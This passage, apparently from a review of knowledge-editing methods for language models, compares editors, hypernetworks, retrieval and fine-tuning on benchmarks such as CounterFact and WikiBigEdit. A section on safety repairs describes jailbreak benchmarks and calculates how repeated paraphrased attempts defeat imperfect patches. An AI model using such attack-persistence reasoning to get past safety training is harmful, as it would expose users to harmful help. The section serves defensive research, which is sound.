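| Editor | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4% | 82.1% | 56.5% |
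| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

ENCORE also kept the model's average score on six general tasks, including MMLU, close to its original level. Better regularisation can therefore prevent the collapse, at least up to 10,000 edits. But ENCORE's editing results use CounterFact's lenient probability scores, and its 60.1% for neighbouring facts is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Scores on general tests such as MMLU can stay steady while many neighbouring facts change.

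### Editing a built-in memory

Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, contain a part that is better suited to editing. Alongside their usual layers, they have a large table of learned vectors for n-grams (short sequences of tokens). When one of these n-grams appears in the input, the model looks up its vector and adds it to the computation.

*EngramEdit*, by Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), changes facts through this table and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It handles a batch of edits as follows.

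1. The model writes four rephrasings of each edit.
2. EngramEdit searches for one vector per edit that makes the model give the new answer to all the wordings when added to the memory's output at the subject's last token.
3. It lists the n-grams of two to four tokens that end at that position in each wording.
4. It solves for one change to each n-gram's vector, covering the whole batch together.

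Let $A$ record which wordings use which n-grams, $U$ hold the changes and $B$ hold the target vectors. The last step minimises

$$\|AU - B\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the change to n-gram $j$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common n-grams. In an edit about "the prime minister of the UK", for example, "the UK" appears in all kinds of questions about the country, while "minister of the UK" is much more specific. EngramEdit therefore puts more of the change into the longer sequence.

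Cai and colleagues tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the n-gram table. The table below gives the scores after 2,000 successive CounterFact edits. MoEEdit is a locate-and-edit method for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts |
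|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

The high score for neighbouring facts is the most impressive result, because other weight editors usually do badly on them. After 5,000 edits, the model also kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning freely, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method.

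To check that the edits took effect through the table, Cai and colleagues switched off the changes for one fact at a time. The model mostly went back to the old answer, but switching off the same number of unrelated changes made no difference.

EngramEdit reduces overlap by giving each n-gram its own update. Like an editor with an external store, it can still fail to find the right entry. About 2% of rephrasings triggered none of the n-grams changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the rephrasing failures. CounterFact's rephrasings usually keep the subject's name, so a question that says "Britain" instead of "the UK" could be much harder.

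These tests stopped at 5,000 edits and used one model. That model's memory simply combines its vectors, while the memories in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next adjust each vector's influence according to context. Cai and colleagues work out how to extend the method to such models but do not test the extension. Even so, EngramEdit is good evidence that changing the base model's design can remove much of the interference that older editors have to work around.

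### Hypernetworks that write adapters

Hypernetworks may also remain useful without MEND's gradient-based design. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, July 2026) describes a hypernetwork that takes facts as text and outputs a LoRA adapter, a small set of low-rank weight changes kept separate from the frozen base model.

As each part grew, the loss fell smoothly as a power law, proportional to $x^{-b}$, where $x$ is the size of that part.

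| What grows | $b$ | Fall in loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hypernetwork | 0.096 | 6.4% |
| Depth of the hypernetwork | 0.088 | 5.9% |
| Facts per example | 0.080 | 5.4% |
| Size of the base model | 0.226 | 14.5% |

The gains are predictable but slow. Halving the loss through width alone would take a hypernetwork about 1,400 times as wide, if the trend continued that far.

Results on unfamiliar subjects were more encouraging. Dhankhar and colleagues kept philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering out of the training data and tested rephrased questions from those fields. Doubling the size of the base model lowered the loss by 7.1% with the hypernetwork, compared with 5.6% for LoRA fine-tuning and 4.7% for full fine-tuning. On questions from familiar fields, both kinds of fine-tuning improved slightly more than the hypernetwork as the base model grew.

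This is some evidence that hypernetworks don't inevitably fail on material outside their training set. PropMEND's poor results on new entities and relations could partly reflect its small training set and base model. However, the experiments do not show that a hypernetwork can handle a long sequence of edits. The hypernetwork's input held at most 52 facts, only one of which was relevant to each question. Covering half a million facts would take nearly 10,000 such groups, and adding their adapters together could bring back the interference that ruined MEND.

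The hypernetwork is also large, with up to about 2.5 billion parameters for a base model of 1.5 billion. Dhankhar and colleagues say this size limits its practical use. They study how to teach a model a fixed collection of facts during training, which they distinguish from knowledge editing.

Later designs only partly share the causes of these limits. Overlap between edits affects all editors that change shared weights, and every store of edits needs a way to find the right entry. But regularisation, normalisation and built-in memories have each raised the number of edits a model can take, without edit training.

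### How many edits people need

WikiBigEdit provides the best available estimate of how many facts might need changing. Thede and colleagues built it by comparing successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and using a language model to turn the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs, or about 3,350 a day. Before any editing, five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters failed to answer an average of 82% of the questions.

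This is an estimate of how quickly a large database changes, not of how often a deployed model needs correcting. WikiBigEdit includes old facts that were newly added to Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral adviser, which few users will ask about. The five-month period roughly matches the gap between releases of large models, so a developer could start again with a new, unedited model instead of accumulating edits for years.

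Keeping a model up to date with an entire encyclopaedia takes hundreds of thousands of edits, but many uses need far fewer. A company might want to correct a few hundred answers about its products, and a news service might need only the day's most important changes. Hundreds of thousands of edits is therefore a poor general standard for model editing.

How reliable an editor needs to be also depends on its use. An editor with 99% reliability would still leave about 5,000 of the WikiBigEdit answers wrong. That could be unacceptable in medicine or law, but it would be a large improvement for a general assistant that had been getting 82% of them wrong. For such an assistant, damage to answers that were already right might matter more than the failed edits.

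### Correcting unsafe behaviour

Safety repairs need fewer edits, but those edits must generalise much better. *EnchTable* (2025) describes model editing as a way to remove or correct harmful behaviour. Developers might want this because, according to *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), major releases improve safety but are infrequent and costly, so users can be left with known problems for a long time. That paper's own solution is a learned prefix that pushes the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. A single prefix can cover a whole class of problems, so developers don't have to make a separate edit for every bad answer.

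*PatchBench* (2026) sets out what a targeted repair has to do. It contains 400 cases in which a model gave harmful help in response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The repair should prevent that help even when the jailbreak is paraphrased, reformatted or translated, while the model should still answer harmless prompts that look similar. The benchmark is for methods that change a model's internal vectors while it runs, but a weight edit would have to meet the same conditions.

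An average score on rephrasings gives false comfort here because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a repair worked for 97% of rewordings, as EngramEdit's factual edits did on CounterFact. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of getting through within 100 tries:

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95.$$

Keeping that chance to 1% would require the repair to work 99.99% of the time. No factual editor discussed here is nearly that reliable on rephrasings, and jailbreaks are probably harder to block than ordinary rephrasings. The lack of generality is therefore a serious obstacle to safety repairs, even if a model needs only one.

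### Retrieval as a rival

Thede and colleagues compared several editors with simple retrieval-augmented generation, which stored all the WikiBigEdit questions and answers, found the two stored questions most similar to each query and placed them in the prompt. Retrieval answered the edited questions almost perfectly and got nearly three times as many right as the editors did. It scored 78.6% on rephrasings and 66.2% when a character such as a pirate or a detective asked the question. Even with the full store, answering took at most twice as long.

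The weaknesses were familiar. Accuracy on rephrasings of older edits fell as the store filled with irrelevant entries. On questions that combined two edited facts, retrieval found both only 10% of the time, because such questions leave out the name that links the facts. Even when it found both, the models did little better than with one. A system that searches again after each reasoning step, as MeLLo does, should do better on such questions.

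*From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) gives the general case against relying on retrieval, which depends on finding the right text, takes up space in the prompt, and makes the system slower and more complex. These are real drawbacks, but most of them apply to SERAC and RECIPE too. Unlike any weight editor, retrieval also works with models whose weights are not public.

The comparison included no edit-trained editor, so it can't show that retrieval beats RLEdit or RECIPE. It also predates the recent progress with normalisation. Thede and colleagues concluded that existing editors seemed unsuitable for large-scale sequential editing, but Ma and colleagues have since run UltraEdit and StableEdit on 500,000 of the same edits. StableEdit did better on every measure with all three models, though the test was lenient.

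### Fine-tuning as a rival

Ordinary fine-tuning performs much better against editors than early editing papers suggested. Thede and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on each of WikiBigEdit's eight periods in turn. It matched or beat the editors they tested without slowing the model's answers, but it began to forget after about 100,000 edits. Averaging each new adapter with the earlier ones largely solved this. The averaged adapter started more slowly, then overtook the ordinary one and kept working through all 506,035 edits.

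Yang, Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning had a poor reputation because earlier tests trained on each edit until the model learned it, then never returned to it. Normal training goes through the whole set repeatedly. They compared the two methods by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B both ways on 1,000 ZsRE edits, divided into five groups. The table shows each group's success rate at the end of training.

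| Training order | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time | 51% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| Repeated passes through all edits | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

With one edit at a time, the model had lost nearly half of the first group of edits by the end. Repeated passes prevented this. Training on several edits per step also damaged the model's general abilities less than training on one.

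They then tested every layer of three models and found that almost any part could learn the edits, which also undermines the idea of locating a fact before editing it. The choice of layer mattered more for handling rephrased prompts and preserving general ability. Changing one MLP matrix in a late layer usually gave a good balance, and they made this part of their method, LocFT-BF.

In the largest test, LocFT-BF made 100,000 ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B. Under free generation, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions, and its average score on general tasks fell from 64.8 to 62.5. But it answered 57.6% of rephrasings correctly. Yang, Tang and colleagues expect training on several wordings of each edit to help, and it improved results in their smaller CounterFact tests.

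Repeated passes also make frequent updates slow. On Llama-3-8B, LocFT-BF took 0.54 seconds per WikiBigEdit edit. At that rate, the 3,350 changes from one day would take half an hour. But each new run has to include the old edits too, so that the model doesn't forget them, and by the end of the five months a full run would take more than three days. A developer could use more GPUs, or update every week or two instead of every day.

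The claim that no other method meets the need therefore looks weak for direct questions about changed facts. Retrieval can answer such questions at the scale of WikiBigEdit, and fine-tuning can learn 100,000 of them almost perfectly in their original wording. Both methods still leave plenty of room for a better editor on reworded questions and questions that combine several edits.

### Tested models and deployed models

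Most editing research uses models far smaller than the ones people rely on.

| Study | Largest model edited (parameters) | Most edits |
|---|---|---|
| *LOKI* (2026), which introduces a weight editor | 8 billion | 1,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 8 billion | 10,000 |
| Thede and colleagues | 8 billion | 506,035 |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 billion | 2 million |
| Cai and colleagues | 68.5 billion | 5,000 |
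| Yang, Tang and colleagues | 72 billion | 100,000 |

Most of these tests used 8-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts.

Deployed models often differ in design as well. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so an editor has to choose which of its sub-networks to change. Cai and colleagues left AlphaEdit out of their comparison because its original formula is written for a single matrix and includes no way to make this choice.

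It is hard to predict how results on small models will carry over to larger ones. Hu and colleagues found less overlap between facts in larger models from the same family, which should make editing safer. But when Yang, Tang and colleagues made 1,000 edits with LocFT-BF, accuracy on rephrasings fell from 83.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to at most 68.3% on the 72-billion-parameter one. In their tests, RLEdit and UltraEdit also did worse at 14 billion parameters than at 7 billion. These editors may simply need different settings for larger models, but less overlap has not yet made larger models easier to edit.
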